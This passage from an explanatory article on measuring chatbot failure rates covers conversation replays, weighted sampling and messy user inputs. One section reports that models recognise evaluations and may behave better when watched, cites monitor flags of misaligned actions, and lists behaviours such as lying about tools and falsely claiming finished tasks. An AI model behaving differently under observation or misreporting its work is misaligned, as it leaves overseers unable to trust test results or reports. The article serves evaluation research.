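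The check after release cannot reveal this bias, because Williams and colleagues excluded the same groups from the real conversations. Suppose the included conversations make up 70% of use and have 20 failures per 100,000 replies, while the excluded 30% have 60. The replay and the check could both give a rate of 20, while the true rate for all users was 32. The researchers acknowledge that their figures best represent the filtered traffic. A developer could learn more by running the same graders on some of the excluded traffic, where its agreements with users allow this, and publishing only the totals.

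Even so, the sample still includes rude and confused people, as long as they left data use switched on.

### Why the history stays fixed

The new model writes only one reply in each replay, and the earlier conversation stays the same. Suppose the parcel company's current chatbot wrongly told a customer that a parcel was lost, and the customer answered "so wheres my refund". A new chatbot that would have found the parcel still has to answer this message in the replay, although it would never have received it in real use. A ruder chatbot benefits from replaying conversations in which its predecessor kept people calm.

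The replay also ends before the user can react. If the new chatbot refuses an undeserved refund, the grader records a success, even though a real fraudster might have got the money on the third attempt. A replay also can't show a confused customer misreading the new chatbot's instructions or giving up because its answers are too long.

Williams and colleagues call their method a single-turn approximation. They say simulating more turns did not meaningfully improve their estimates in early experiments, but they give no figures. The breakdown of errors offers some support for this claim. GPT-5.4's own conversations include users' reactions to its earlier replies, and using these conversations instead of GPT-5.2's never changed an estimate by more than about 2.5-fold. Average rates for two similar models may therefore depend little on such reactions. This is weaker evidence about persistent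 attackers, who are rare and whose later attempts matter most.

The old replies can also affect how well the new model performs. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared models' success on the last turn of a task with and without the earlier assistant replies in view. Each model was tested on 48 tasks. In 34 cases a model succeeded only without the earlier replies, and in five it succeeded only with them. This gives some reason to expect that an old model's mistakes could worsen a new model's answer in a replay, making the new model look worse than it is, although the experiment did not replay one model's conversations with another.

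### Whether models recognise the test

A model that can tell it is being tested may behave better than it would with real users. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that models' awareness of being tested had influenced the results of alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

Williams and colleagues measured how easily GPT-5.2 could recognise different tests. They showed the model complete conversations and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. They also had a monitor read the model's reasoning from each conversation and count how often the model considered how someone might grade or oversee it.

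| Source of conversations | Classified as a test | Reasoning about grading or oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.38% | 0.12% |
| Replay | 5.12% | 0.076% |
| Tests for hidden plotting against developers | 99.99% | 61.87% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench (programming) | 100% | 29.06% |
| MonorepoBench (programming) | 99.51% | 16.91% |
| AIME (mathematics) | 99.93% | 1.46% |
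| OpenAI-Proof QA (question answering) | 98.89% | 0.84% |

GPT-5.2 identified nearly all the ordinary tests, mostly from obvious features such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. When it mistook real conversations for tests, the users were mostly trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork. An evaluation set of tidy, complete requests from cooperative users might also look like a test, though the study did not examine this.

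When asked, GPT-5.2 classified almost every mathematics problem as a test, but it rarely reasoned about grading while solving one. Knowing that a problem comes from a test probably doesn't change the answer much in mathematics, but it could affect it a lot in tests of honesty or obedience.

The comparison also favored the replay because GPT-5.2 was continuing conversations it had begun, whereas a new model has to continue another model's. In September 2026 OpenAI reported results for this harder case, from a replay of 54,218 internal Codex tasks with GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of tasks and Sol's in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic. When another model had to choose between Astra's simulated work and the original, it mistook the simulation for the real one 42.6% of the time, fairly close to the 50%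 expected from guessing. OpenAI considers this test a better measure than the rate of test awareness, because several models produced the original traffic and they may differ in how often they mention tests.

In that replay, OpenAI's monitor flagged seriously misaligned actions in 34 of Astra's tasks and 73 of Sol's. Awareness of the test might have made Astra more careful, but Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol in tasks where neither model mentioned being tested. The models could still have been aware of the test without writing it down, and OpenAI found in the same report that Astra's written reasoning is less revealing than Sol's.

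### Replaying WildChat

Outside evaluators without access to OpenAI's private conversations can replay conversations from WildChat, whose users agreed to publication. Williams and colleagues took 100,000 random WildChat conversations and had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final reply. The failure rates in these replies differed from those in real ChatGPT use by an average of 2.44-fold, compared with 1.75-fold for replays of recent private conversations.

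That is surprisingly good for conversations two to three years old. When the team used WildChat to predict which of two models would have the lower rate of a given failure, the prediction was right only 63.9% of the time, though this is better than chance.

A companion post, *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), reports larger average errors for the dishonest and otherwise misaligned behaviours. It gives averages with and without the model's private reasoning, which outsiders usually can't see.

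| Source | Models | Average error, grader sees reasoning | Average error, grader does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues | GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 | 2.5-fold | 3.1-fold |
| Sheahan and Carroll | The same three, plus o3 and GPT-5 | 3.6-fold | 4.0-fold |

Sheahan and Carroll attribute such differences to the two extra models. The lists of behaviours also differ slightly. In both analyses, hiding the reasoning raised the average error only somewhat, but the error roughly tripled for one behaviour, presenting uncertain information as certain.

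Some forecasts were much worse than the averages suggest. Six of the behaviours, including lying about tools and falsely claiming to have finished a task, arise mainly when a model works as an agent, using tools over many steps. Sheahan and Carroll report that errors for these six were about 37 times as large as for the rest. This is hard to reconcile with an average of 3.6-fold across eight behaviours that include all six, though a few enormous errors or a different way of averaging may explain it. Larger errors for agentic behaviours still make sense, because WildChat contains little agentic work. About 67% of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting.

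### What outside evaluators can conclude

An outside evaluator who replays WildChat can learn roughly which conversational failures are common and which are rare, but the rates themselves are very uncertain. According to Sheahan and Carroll, 95% of the forecasts were within about 11-fold of the real rate. If a WildChat replay finds 20 failures per 100,000 replies, the real figure could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 220. The evaluator could report that the failure probably occurs in fewer than 1% of replies, but not that it is rarer than a failure with a measured rate of 40 per 100,000.

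Outsiders may also predict failure rates less accurately than OpenAI did. Sheahan and Carroll ran the replay through the safety systems OpenAI uses in its product. An outsider using the API may get the model without some of those safeguards, or with different instructions, which would add to the environment error.

The validation also covers only OpenAI's models in ChatGPT. WildChat's users were talking to OpenAI models, so its conversations may suit ChatGPT better than other companies' chatbots. Sheahan and Carroll replayed 10,000 WildChat prompts with 15 models from four companies and asked GPT-5.4 to flag any reply it considered misaligned. Eleven of those models also appeared in published results from Petri, an automated auditing tool from Anthropic, and the two methods ranked them almost identically. But no one compared the flags with real failure rates at the other companies. Sheahan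 and Carroll warn that an OpenAI judge might favour OpenAI's models. They got nearly the same ranking from a second judge, o3, but that is also an OpenAI model.

No other laboratory seems to have published a replication by early December 2026. The most useful independent evidence would be a forecast that another developer froze before release and then checked against its own traffic. Anthropic took a different approach when its Claude Opus 4.8 model often mentioned being tested. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, reports that the company relied on trial use by its own staff and on sandboxes that it believed the model could not distinguish from real use. Those methods can reveal bad behaviour, but they can't give a failure rate for the public because staff are not a random sample of users.

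Companies that build on such models have begun to simulate conversations too. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how Nubank, a digital bank, runs new customer-service agents through simulated conversations before customers use them. A batch of 100 takes less than ten minutes, and the screening has caught agents that failed to use their tools properly. Nubank does not treat the results as forecasts, and decides whether to release an agent based on tests with real customers. The parcel company could combine the two approaches by replaying last month's messages, writing down the expected failure rate, and then giving the new chatbot to a randomly chosen 5% of customers. If the forecast was 1.5% and the real rate was 4%, the company would learn this before the other 95% got the chatbot.

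## Oversampling difficult cases and weighting them back

If 1.2% of the parcel company's conversations are hostile, staff who label 2,000 random ones will find only about 24, too few to learn much about how the chatbot handles hostility. They would find far more by concentrating on conversations that a classifier flags as suspicious. That sample would be badly unrepresentative, but the company would have set each conversation's chance of selection, so it could correct the distortion with weights based on those chances.

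### Sampling in two stages

The method has five steps:

1. A cheap classifier scores every conversation in the log for signs of hostility.
2. The company sorts the conversations into strata by score and counts each stratum.
3. It draws conversations at random within each stratum, taking a larger fraction of the suspicious ones.
4. People label the drawn conversations carefully, without seeing the scores.
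5. Each labelled conversation gets a weight equal to one divided by its chance of being drawn.

If the log is too large to score in full, the company can score a random tenth of the conversations. If one of those conversations then has a 1 in 50 chance of being labelled, its overall chance is 1 in 500, so its weight is 500.

The weighted share of hostile conversations is called the Horvitz–Thompson estimator:

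prevalence = (1 / *N*) × sum of *y* / *π*

Here *N* is the number of conversations in the log, *y* is 1 for a hostile conversation and 0 for any other, and *π* is the conversation's chance of being drawn. The sum covers only the labelled conversations. A hostile conversation with a 1 in 50 chance of being drawn counts as 50 conversations when it is drawn, so over many samples it counts once on average, as it should.

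The classifier only determines which conversations people review. A poor one makes the method less efficient, but Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) point out in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* that it cannot bias the result, because people make the final decisions. This holds only if every conversation has some chance of being drawn.

### A worked example

Suppose the log has a million conversations and the classifier flags 5% of them. Staff label 1,000 from each stratum.

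| Stratum | Conversations | Labelled | Weight | Hostile, found | Hostile, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 50,000 | 1,000 | 50 | 200 | 10,000 |
| Unflagged | 950,000 | 1,000 | 950 | 2 | 1,900 |
| **Total** | **1,000,000** | **2,000** | | **202** | **11,900** |

The estimated prevalence is 11,900 in a million, or 1.19%. Without the weights, the estimate would be 202 out of 2,000, or 10.1%, which is more than eight times as high.

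To find the standard error, let *W* be a stratum's share of the log, *p* the share of its labelled conversations that are hostile, and *n* the number labelled:

standard error = √(sum of *W*² × *p* × (1 − *p*) / *n*)

The flagged stratum contributes 0.05² × 0.2 × 0.8 / 1,000, or 0.0000004, to the variance, and the unflagged one contributes 0.95² × 0.002 × 0.998 / 1,000, or 0.0000018. Each term should also be multiplied by the fraction of the stratum left unlabelled, but that is almost 1 here. The standard error is the square root of the sum, 0.0015, or 0.15 percentage points. A simple random sample of 2,000 would have a standard error of 0.24 points, and matching 0.15 would take about 5,300 random labels.

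Staff found only two hostile conversations in the unflagged stratum, but that stratum accounts for about 82% of the estimate's variance (the squared standard error). Each of the two stands for 950 others, so finding a third would have raised the estimate to 1.29%. With so few cases, the usual 95% interval of 0.9% to 1.5% is also misleading. A method better suited to small counts gives about 1.0% to 1.7%.

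If the company used all 2,000 labels on flagged conversations, it would estimate a prevalence of 1.00%, with a 95% interval of about 0.91% to 1.09%. This estimate would look more precise but would leave out every hostile conversation that the classifier missed.

Wei and colleagues built a simple keyword filter for comments on news sites that missed much more than this classifier does. It caught only a third of the toxic comments, but it still classified nearly 95% of all comments correctly because most were harmless.

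The weights also matter when the company studies how the chatbot handled the hostile inputs. Suppose it mishandled 40 of the 200 flagged cases and both of the unflagged ones. The unweighted failure rate is 42 out of 202, or 21%. The weighted rate is (40 × 50 + 2 × 950) / 11,900, or 33%. Attacks that evade the classifier may also be the ones that work on the chatbot, but they barely affect the unweighted rate.

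### Dividing the labels between strata

A stratum deserves more labels if it is large or if its conversations vary a lot in what is being measured. Neyman allocation, named after the statistician Jerzy Neyman, gives the split with the smallest standard error:

labels for a stratum = total labels × (*W* × *σ*) / (sum of *W* × *σ*)

For yes-or-no labels, the standard deviation *σ* is √(*p* × (1 − *p*)). It is 0.4 in the flagged stratum and 0.045 in the unflagged one. Multiplying each by its stratum's share of conversations gives 0.020 and 0.042, so about a third of the labels should go to the flagged conversations.

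| Division of 2,000 labels | Flagged | Unflagged | Hostile cases expected | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | about 100 | about 1,900 | 24 | 0.24 |
| In proportion to stratum size | 100 | 1,900 | 24 | 0.22 |
| Neyman allocation | 641 | 1,359 | 131 | 0.14 |
| Equal | 1,000 | 1,000 | 202 | 0.15 |
| Nearly all flagged | 1,900 | 100 | 380 | 0.43 |

The equal split is almost as precise as the best split and yields 71 more hostile cases, so a company that also wants to study those cases may prefer it. Putting nearly all the labels into the flagged stratum yields the largest number of hostile cases but a worse prevalence estimate than simple random sampling.

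A sampling design that suits one question can be bad for another. If the company used the same 2,000 labels from the equal split to estimate how many conversations lack a tracking number, and missing numbers were unrelated to the flag, the estimate would be only about as precise as one from 1,100 random labels, because half of the 2,000 come from 5% of the log.

Neyman allocation requires the standard deviations, which nobody knows before labelling. The usual solution is a pilot, in which staff label a few conversations per stratum and use the results to divide the remaining labels. But about 90% of the time, a pilot of 50 unflagged conversations would include no hostile ones. The estimated standard deviation for that stratum would then be zero, and the formula would assign it no further labels. Wei and colleagues avoid this by adding one imaginary violation and one imaginary harmless item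 to each stratum's pilot results. In our example, that would send about 1,730 labels to the unflagged stratum, more than necessary, but the standard error would still be only 0.16 points. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) cites earlier work showing that a split estimated from a small, noisy pilot can be worse than an equal one.

Wei and colleagues also tried the method on six Reddit forums, looking for personal attacks that moderators had left up. They sorted comments into eight strata by classifier score and labelled 50 from each. From these pilots they calculated that stratified sampling would need 15% to 42% fewer labels than random sampling for the same precision. The savings are smaller than in our example, where attacks are rarer and the classifier is better at finding them. The classifier had been trained on a different forum, which suggests that a company can benefit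 from a classifier that was not built for its own users.

### How platforms measure rare harmful content

Social media companies faced this problem before chatbot companies did. Wei and colleagues calculate that estimating a prevalence of 0.1% to within a fifth of its value requires labeling about 96,000 randomly sampled items.

Facebook (2019) defines prevalence as the share of views that go to content breaking its rules. It samples content in proportion to views, so a post with a million views is a million times more likely to be drawn than a post with one. The company then labels the sample. This measures how often people encounter such content, which can be very different from its share of all posts. A chatbot company has a similar choice between counting messages, conversations and users.

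Facebook's parent company, Meta, also publishes the precision of its enforcement, meaning the share of the content it acted on that broke the rules. For this figure, Meta samples only content it has acted on. This is like reading only the flagged stratum, and it gives no information about the violations Meta missed.

A change in labelling can look like a change in behaviour. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Instagram appeared to rise from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta attributes the rise to better training for reviewers and changes in how they work. The new figure may well be more accurate, but the difference is not evidence of a trend. Meta says it will also begin using AI tools to measure prevalence, which could cause another break in the series.

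*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Pinterest that uses AI to label sampled content. It has measured the prevalence of violating content every day for over a year. Each item's chance of selection depends on its views multiplied by a risk score from Pinterest's safety models. A small constant added to the score keeps every item in the sampling frame, and items without a score get a typical one, so new material can still be drawn. The system then weights the results to correct for the unequal chances of selection.

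In three policy areas, this design sampled 6 to 11 times as many violations as sampling by views alone. Pinterest keeps the actual prevalence figures confidential, so outsiders cannot check them. But the team published a simulation with all its settings, in which the estimates had almost no bias.

### Correcting wrong labels

So far we have assumed that the final labels are right. Let *r* be the share of hostile inputs that a labeller catches, and *f* the share of harmless inputs that it wrongly calls hostile. Then:

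measured prevalence = *r* × true prevalence + *f* × (1 − true prevalence)

Rearranging this gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which epidemiologists developed for imperfect medical tests:

true prevalence = (measured prevalence − *f*) / (*r* − *f*)

Suppose an AI labeller catches 90% of hostile inputs and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. Correcting for these errors changes a measured prevalence of 1.19% only slightly, to 1.21%, because the missed attacks and the false alarms almost cancel. But it reduces a measured prevalence of 0.2% to 0.11%, because nearly half the flagged inputs are harmless. When a behaviour is rare, false alarms distort the estimate far more than misses do, because there are so many harmless inputs to mislabel.

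The correction also adds uncertainty. If the company estimated the 0.1% false-alarm rate from one mistake in 1,000 harmless conversations, its standard error is 0.1 percentage points, about as large as the corrected prevalence of 0.11%. Measuring a small *f* precisely takes many harmless examples, so Dobi and colleagues normally report the uncorrected figure. They apply the correction only when *f* reaches about a tenth of the measured prevalence, or when the difference from human labels is large enough to be mistaken for a real trend.

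The validation sample has to represent the whole log. Flagged conversations are harder to judge, because many are rude without being hostile. Suppose the labeller wrongly marks as hostile 5% of harmless flagged conversations and 0.05% of harmless unflagged ones. Its overall false-alarm rate is then about 0.25%. A company that validated it only on flagged conversations would use 5% instead, and the formula would turn 1.19% into a prevalence of −4.5%. Dobi and colleagues avoid this problem by drawing the validation examples from the same weighted sample. The company could also correct each stratum separately, if it has enough validated labels in each.

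A grader's error rates can also depend on which model wrote the answer. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had AI judges grade two models' answers to biology questions. For one judge, *r* − *f* was 0.38 on one model's answers and 0.09 on the other's. The correction divides by this difference, so a small value magnifies errors. When Fiedler applied one model's error rates to both, one comparison ranked the worse model higher with high confidence. The parcel company should validate its grader separately on each chatbot it compares.

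### Combining AI labels with a small human sample

Another approach is to have an AI label a large random sample and people label a small part of it. *Prediction-powered inference* is the general name for methods that combine the two. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) presents a software library for them. A common version is:

estimate = human average + *λ* × (AI average on the large sample − AI average on the human-labelled part)

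Suppose people find that 1.2% of the small sample is hostile, while the AI finds 1.6% there and 1.5% in the large sample. The small sample seems to contain a slightly higher share of hostile conversations than the large one, so the estimate should come down. It falls to 1.1% if *λ* (lambda) is 1 and stays at 1.2% if *λ* is 0, because the AI labels then have no effect. A variant called PPI++ chooses the *λ* that minimizes the variance, so a useless AI labeller has little influence. In Fiedler's simulations, its intervals remained close to their stated 95% coverage even with poor judges, while the Rogan–Gladen correction with shared error rates did much worse.

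But this method may add little once the company has used the AI scores to form strata. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, tested both uses of the scores on three sets of human preferences between chatbot answers and on 19 question-answering systems. They sorted items into ten bins by score, sampled in proportion to bin size and took a weighted average of the human labels. Adding the best fixed correction of the kind shown above reduced the mean squared error by only another 1.00% to 5.27%.

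More elaborate designs had mixed results. Liu and colleagues used a pilot to divide labels unequally, then made the split less extreme. This reduced the error for 17 of the 19 question-answering systems but in only one of eight preference tests. For the question-answering systems, the 95% intervals contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time. The team recommends starting with proportional sampling within score bins.

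That advice is good for outcomes that are common in every bin, but it doesn't carry over easily to rare attacks. In our example, moving from proportional to equal allocation more than halves the mean squared error. Liu and colleagues did find that unequal allocation can backfire when the scores are confident but human judgements vary, and that danger applies here too. If a classifier confidently passed a new kind of attack, the company would put too few labels where the attacks are.

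Average error rates can also hide a pattern in the mistakes. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) found that AI labels of forum comments created a false link between addressing someone as "you" and an escalating argument. Correcting for the labeller's validated error rates did not remove it. The bias did not appear in chatbot dialogues, so it may not affect the parcel company, but the paper's advice is still useful. It recommends using AI labels to help choose which comments people read and basing the final result on the human labels.

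### Blind spots and extreme weights

Classifiers often miss abuse that is new or in a language they handle badly. Suppose 1,000 of the company's million conversations are attacks in Polish and the classifier flags none of them. The estimate is still unbiased because these attacks remain in the unflagged stratum. But a sample of 1,000 from that stratum will contain only about one on average, and about a third of such samples will contain none. If the log has 20,000 Polish conversations, the company can make them a separate stratum and label 200, which should include about ten attacks.

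The company also needs labellers who read Polish. If an AI does the labelling and misses the same attacks as the classifier, it will label them harmless however often the company samples them, and weighting cannot correct those labels.

Staff must leave a hostile conversation in the unflagged stratum if they find it there, even if it seems to belong in the flagged one. Its weight depends on its chance of selection when the sample was drawn, which was 1 in 950. Moving the two hostile conversations found in the unflagged stratum would lower the estimate from 1.19% to 1.01%. Staff should also keep conversations from customer complaints out of the weighted sample, because nobody knows their chance of selection, but can include them in the stress test.

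Weights can become extreme when the company gives each conversation its own chance of selection based on its score. In a log of a million conversations, a single hostile one sampled with a 1 in 100,000 chance adds ten percentage points to the estimated prevalence. In Pinterest's simulation, making selection depend on the risk score narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%, and squaring the score narrowed it by a further 15% or so. Raising the score to the fourth power increased violations to 20% of the sample but made the interval 2.9 times as wide as with the plain score, because a few heavily weighted items dominated each estimate.

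The simplest protection is to give every conversation a minimum chance of selection. The company can also cap the weights, which reduces the noise but introduces some bias. It should set the cap before seeing the labels so that it can't choose the cap that gives the most flattering result.

### The refusal study's two samples

Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, studied whether people stop talking to a chatbot after it refuses a request. Kireyev compared similar requests that the same model sometimes refused and sometimes answered, and checked whether the user sent another message. For three models in WildChat, Kireyev used a general sample of traffic and a risk-enriched one. The risk-enriched sample consisted of conversations whose opening message scored above 0.01 on OpenAI's moderation tool, up to a limit for each model.

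With GPT-4o, a refusal reduced the share of users who continued by 7.6 percentage points in the general sample and 2.9 in the enriched one. Kireyev concludes that the effect of a refusal depends partly on the users and warns against ranking models across the two samples. The warning is sensible, but this gap is weak evidence. The two 95% intervals overlap, and if the samples were independent, a gap this large would arise by chance about 7% of the time.

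The paper's counts give a stronger reason to keep the samples separate. Kireyev also restricted the general sample to conversations scoring above 0.01. If the enriched sample were just a larger draw from the same conversations, the models should have refused about as often in both samples. The table shows how often the first reply was a refusal.

| Model | General sample, scores above 0.01 | Risk-enriched sample |
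|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3% | 13.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.3% | 4.0% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 1.8% | 14.5% |

The rates differ by as much as eightfold, in both directions, so the samples must differ in more than their scores. A few busy users may explain part of this. GPT-4.1-mini's enriched sample has 20,690 conversations from only 1,017 IP addresses. Kireyev was measuring the effect of refusals and did not need to estimate how common they were. But weighting the enriched sample by score alone would not give WildChat's overall refusal rate.

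Results also look more certain than they are when the analysis ignores that some users contributed many conversations. In the enriched sample for GPT-3.5-turbo, refusals seemed to make people 8.2 points more likely to continue, with a 95% interval of 6.0 to 10.3. That interval treated all 29,936 conversations as independent. When Kireyev grouped them by user, the standard error grew 6.55-fold and the interval widened to −5.9 to 22.2. The estimate was only about as precise as one from 700 independent conversations. Many of the users who continued were retrying the request that the model had just refused.

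The parcel company can handle this by repeatedly resampling whole users, instead of single conversations, to compute its interval. It could also draw one conversation per user, but then each conversation from a user with 50 is one-fiftieth as likely to be drawn as the conversation from a user with only one, and the weights must account for that.

The refusal rate also changed over time. In the enriched sample for one fixed version of GPT-4 Turbo, it rose from 8.4% in November 2023 to 25.4% in March 2024, probably because the requests changed. A company that sampled only in November would have badly underestimated the March rate.

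The weights can also go out of date as the log changes. If the share of flagged conversations rises from 5% to 8% and the hostile share within each stratum stays the same, the true prevalence rises from 1.19% to 1.78%. A company still using last month's stratum sizes would report 1.19%. It should count the strata and draw the sample over the same period. If the classifier merely becomes less accurate, the estimate stays unbiased but becomes noisier. In Pinterest's simulation, severely degraded risk scores widened the interval by 63%.

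Estimated refusal rates in Kireyev's study can depend heavily on the choice of AI judge. The study covered only conversations that opened in English, and its two judges agreed on 89% of first replies. But in GPT-4o-mini's general sample, the main labels included 978 refusals and the second judge's included 339, which would give estimated refusal rates of 13.3% and 4.6%.

### A model sampling statement

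A short statement published with the score lets readers check what the score covers. The statement should name the excluded traffic, as Williams and colleagues did for ChatGPT, and report prevalence and stress tests separately. The parcel company's statement might read as follows, with invented details added to the worked example.

| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| Target population | All customer conversations with the chatbot in November 2026 |
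| Sampling frame | 1,000,000 conversations from customers who allow analysis, about 88% of the target population |
| Exclusions | Customers who refused analysis; conversations deleted before sampling. We do not know their rate of hostile inputs. |
| Strata | 50,000 flagged and 950,000 unflagged conversations, sorted by one fixed version of the classifier |
| Chances of selection | 1 in 50 for flagged conversations and 1 in 950 for unflagged ones, drawn at random |
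| Weights | 50 and 950, with no cap |
| Label error | Two people read each conversation without seeing the flag. They disagreed on 38 of 2,000, and a third person decided. We applied no correction. |
| Repeated users | The 202 hostile conversations came from 193 customers, none of whom supplied more than three. |
| Prevalence scores | Hostile inputs: 1.19% of conversations in the frame (95% interval about 1.0% to 1.7%). Hostile inputs that the chatbot mishandled: 0.39%, about half of which rests on two conversations. |
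| Stress-test score | Hired testers obtained an undeserved refund in 61 of 500 trials, with up to 20 attempts per trial. This is not an estimate of how often customers succeed. |

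## Collecting careless and strange inputs

Weights can give careless and strange inputs their proper share of a score only if the evaluation set contains realistic examples of them. Before collecting any, the parcel company has to decide which kinds it needs and what a good reply to each would be.

### What goes wrong and how to respond

| Problem | Example | Good response |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling or speech-recognition error | "pracel not arived", or "partial" for "parcel" on the phone | Repair: work out the meaning and answer |
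| Missing fact | "wheres my pakage its been a week" | Question: ask for the tracking number |
| Contradiction | "It never came and the box was crushed" | Question: ask which is true |
| Change of mind | "Send it to my office. Actually no, leave it next door" | Repair: follow the later instruction |
| Mixed languages | "Mein Paket is stuck in customs, was soll ich do?" | Repair: answer in the customer's main language |
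| Pasted fragment | Half of a delivery email, with no question | Question: ask what the customer wants |
| Message meant for someone else | "Running late, key is under the pot" | Decline: point out the likely mistake and do nothing |
| Bare greeting | "hi" | Question: ask how to help |

The right response also depends on how much harm a wrong guess would do. A chatbot can safely read "Brimingham" as Birmingham when it looks up a depot's opening hours, but it should check with the user before it redirects a parcel there.

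In Sheahan and Carroll's WildChat sample, 3% of conversations contained only a greeting. That figure excludes people who said hello and then asked something, so the share of conversations that open with a greeting is probably higher. If a chatbot never fails on greetings and fails on 5% of other inputs, making greetings 3% of the dataset lowers its overall failure rate only to 4.85%.

### When people describe the problem themselves

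*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a randomized trial by Bean and colleagues (2026). Language models tested alone identified the correct medical condition in 94.9% of scenarios, but members of the public who used the same models identified it in fewer than 34.5% of cases.

The trial tested GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+ with 1,298 participants and ten scenarios. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) reports that people with a model did no better than a control group without one. The current version of *Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs like ChatGPT* (2024) adds that the people with a model were no better at choosing the right level of care and were worse at identifying relevant conditions.

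Poor inputs explain only part of the gap. Bean and colleagues found that people and models exchanged incomplete information, and that people had trouble using the models' suggestions. A test that grades only the model's replies would miss the second problem. The participants also worked from scenarios, whereas a patient at home may not know which symptom matters. The trial shows that ordinary, probably cooperative people can leave out enough to spoil the result. Nobody seems to have repeated it with 2026 models.

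Hua and colleagues ran a much smaller experiment on three models in July 2026. They wrote four cases that open with vague messages, such as "throwing up feel sick maybe food poisning", and reveal the danger later. In 9 of the 12 combinations of case and model, the model gave home-care advice before the patient had answered any question. The patient in the vomiting case was a diabetic who had skipped insulin, but none of the models asked at first about chronic illness or regular medicines. The models handled these harmless-sounding openings worse than "chest hurt", which all three answered first with warnings and questions.

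A general instruction to ask the most important questions first reduced the 9 cases to none. Even then, only one of the three models asked the vomiting patient about illness or medicines in its first reply. The researchers ran each combination once and chose the cases as demonstrations, so the counts show that this behaviour occurs but not how common it is. Hua and colleagues also note that early advice is not always unsafe.

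### Facts that arrive one at a time

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) measured how much worse models perform when they receive instructions gradually. They took 600 complete instructions for six kinds of task, including programming, arithmetic and summarizing documents, and split each into pieces. For example, they split a problem about making snowballs into five messages, with the question of how long the job would take in the first and the speed, the target number and the rate of melting in later ones.

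Each of 15 models then did every task in three formats, ten times in each:

- the original instruction
- all the pieces together in one message
- the pieces one at a time, from a language model playing the user

The models kept 95.1% of their original score on average when all the pieces came in one message, but only 61% when the pieces came one at a time. Rewording therefore accounts for about 5 points of the 39-point loss, and gradual delivery for the other 34.

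The models often guessed the missing details, answered too early and then relied on their own wrong answers. Scores in the best runs fell by 16%, and the gap between the best and worst runs more than doubled, so an evaluator who runs each conversation only once may get a misleading result for any one task.

The problem does not seem to depend on the simulated user's perhaps unrealistically slow pace of at most one piece per message. In a follow-up with two models and 31 instructions, splitting an instruction into just two messages was enough to cause it. Laban and colleagues think their figures probably understate the loss in real use, because their simulated user always supplied every fact in the end. Real customers may leave before they have given all the facts.

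Newer models still lose accuracy when a task is split across several messages. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, Laban's team repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward, and the loss shrank from 39% to 33%. The improvement may be smaller, because the article describes the new test as a comparison with all the pieces in one message, and the original loss measured that way was about 36%. Laban expects larger drops with users who change their minds.

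Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, ran a similar test on five models. GPT-5.6 Luna lost 13.7 points out of 100, Grok 4.5 lost 16.4 and the much older GPT-4o lost 19.3. These drops can't be compared directly with Laban's 39%, which is a percentage of the original score.

Training can remove much of the accuracy loss that occurs when users give instructions gradually. *Found in Conversation* (2026) describes training a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to wait to answer until it had the missing facts. Its accuracy on gradual instructions rose from 44.7% to 71.7%. A company whose evaluation set contains only complete requests would not notice such an improvement.

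Rewording can matter more if the chatbot searches documents before answering, as the parcel company's chatbot might search its help pages. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) found that splitting a question into conversational pieces changed which documents the system retrieved, even when the meaning stayed the same. Every retrieval method in the study did worse on average when questions were split this way.

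### Messy wording with all the facts

In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) tested whether typing errors and tone affect the medical advice that language models give. They altered about 200 patient messages in nine ways without changing the medical facts, and gave them to GPT-4 and three other models of that period. Models can answer the same message differently each time, so the researchers repeated the original messages and measured how much more the advice changed when they altered them. The table shows some results for one question, whether the patient should manage the problem at home.

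| Alteration | Extra changes in advice (points) | Extra cases of wrongly advising home care (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Dramatic language ("Oh god", "really") | 12.9 | 5.9 |
| Uncertain language ("I think", "maybe") | 9.8 | 2.3 |
| Random typing errors | 7.0 | 1.8 |
| Extra spaces and line breaks | 6.4 | 3.1 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 4.6 |

Typing errors changed the advice fairly often but added fewer harmful mistakes than any other alteration in the table. Writing everything in lower case, as many people do on a phone, added more than twice as many.

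In a second experiment, with about 1,300 diagnostic cases, typing errors reduced accuracy by 6.5 to 7.5 points. Almost every other change the researchers tried had a similar effect. Capital letters, exclamation marks and a change of the patient's gender each reduced accuracy by 5 to 8 points, so the drop is hard to attribute to typing errors in particular.

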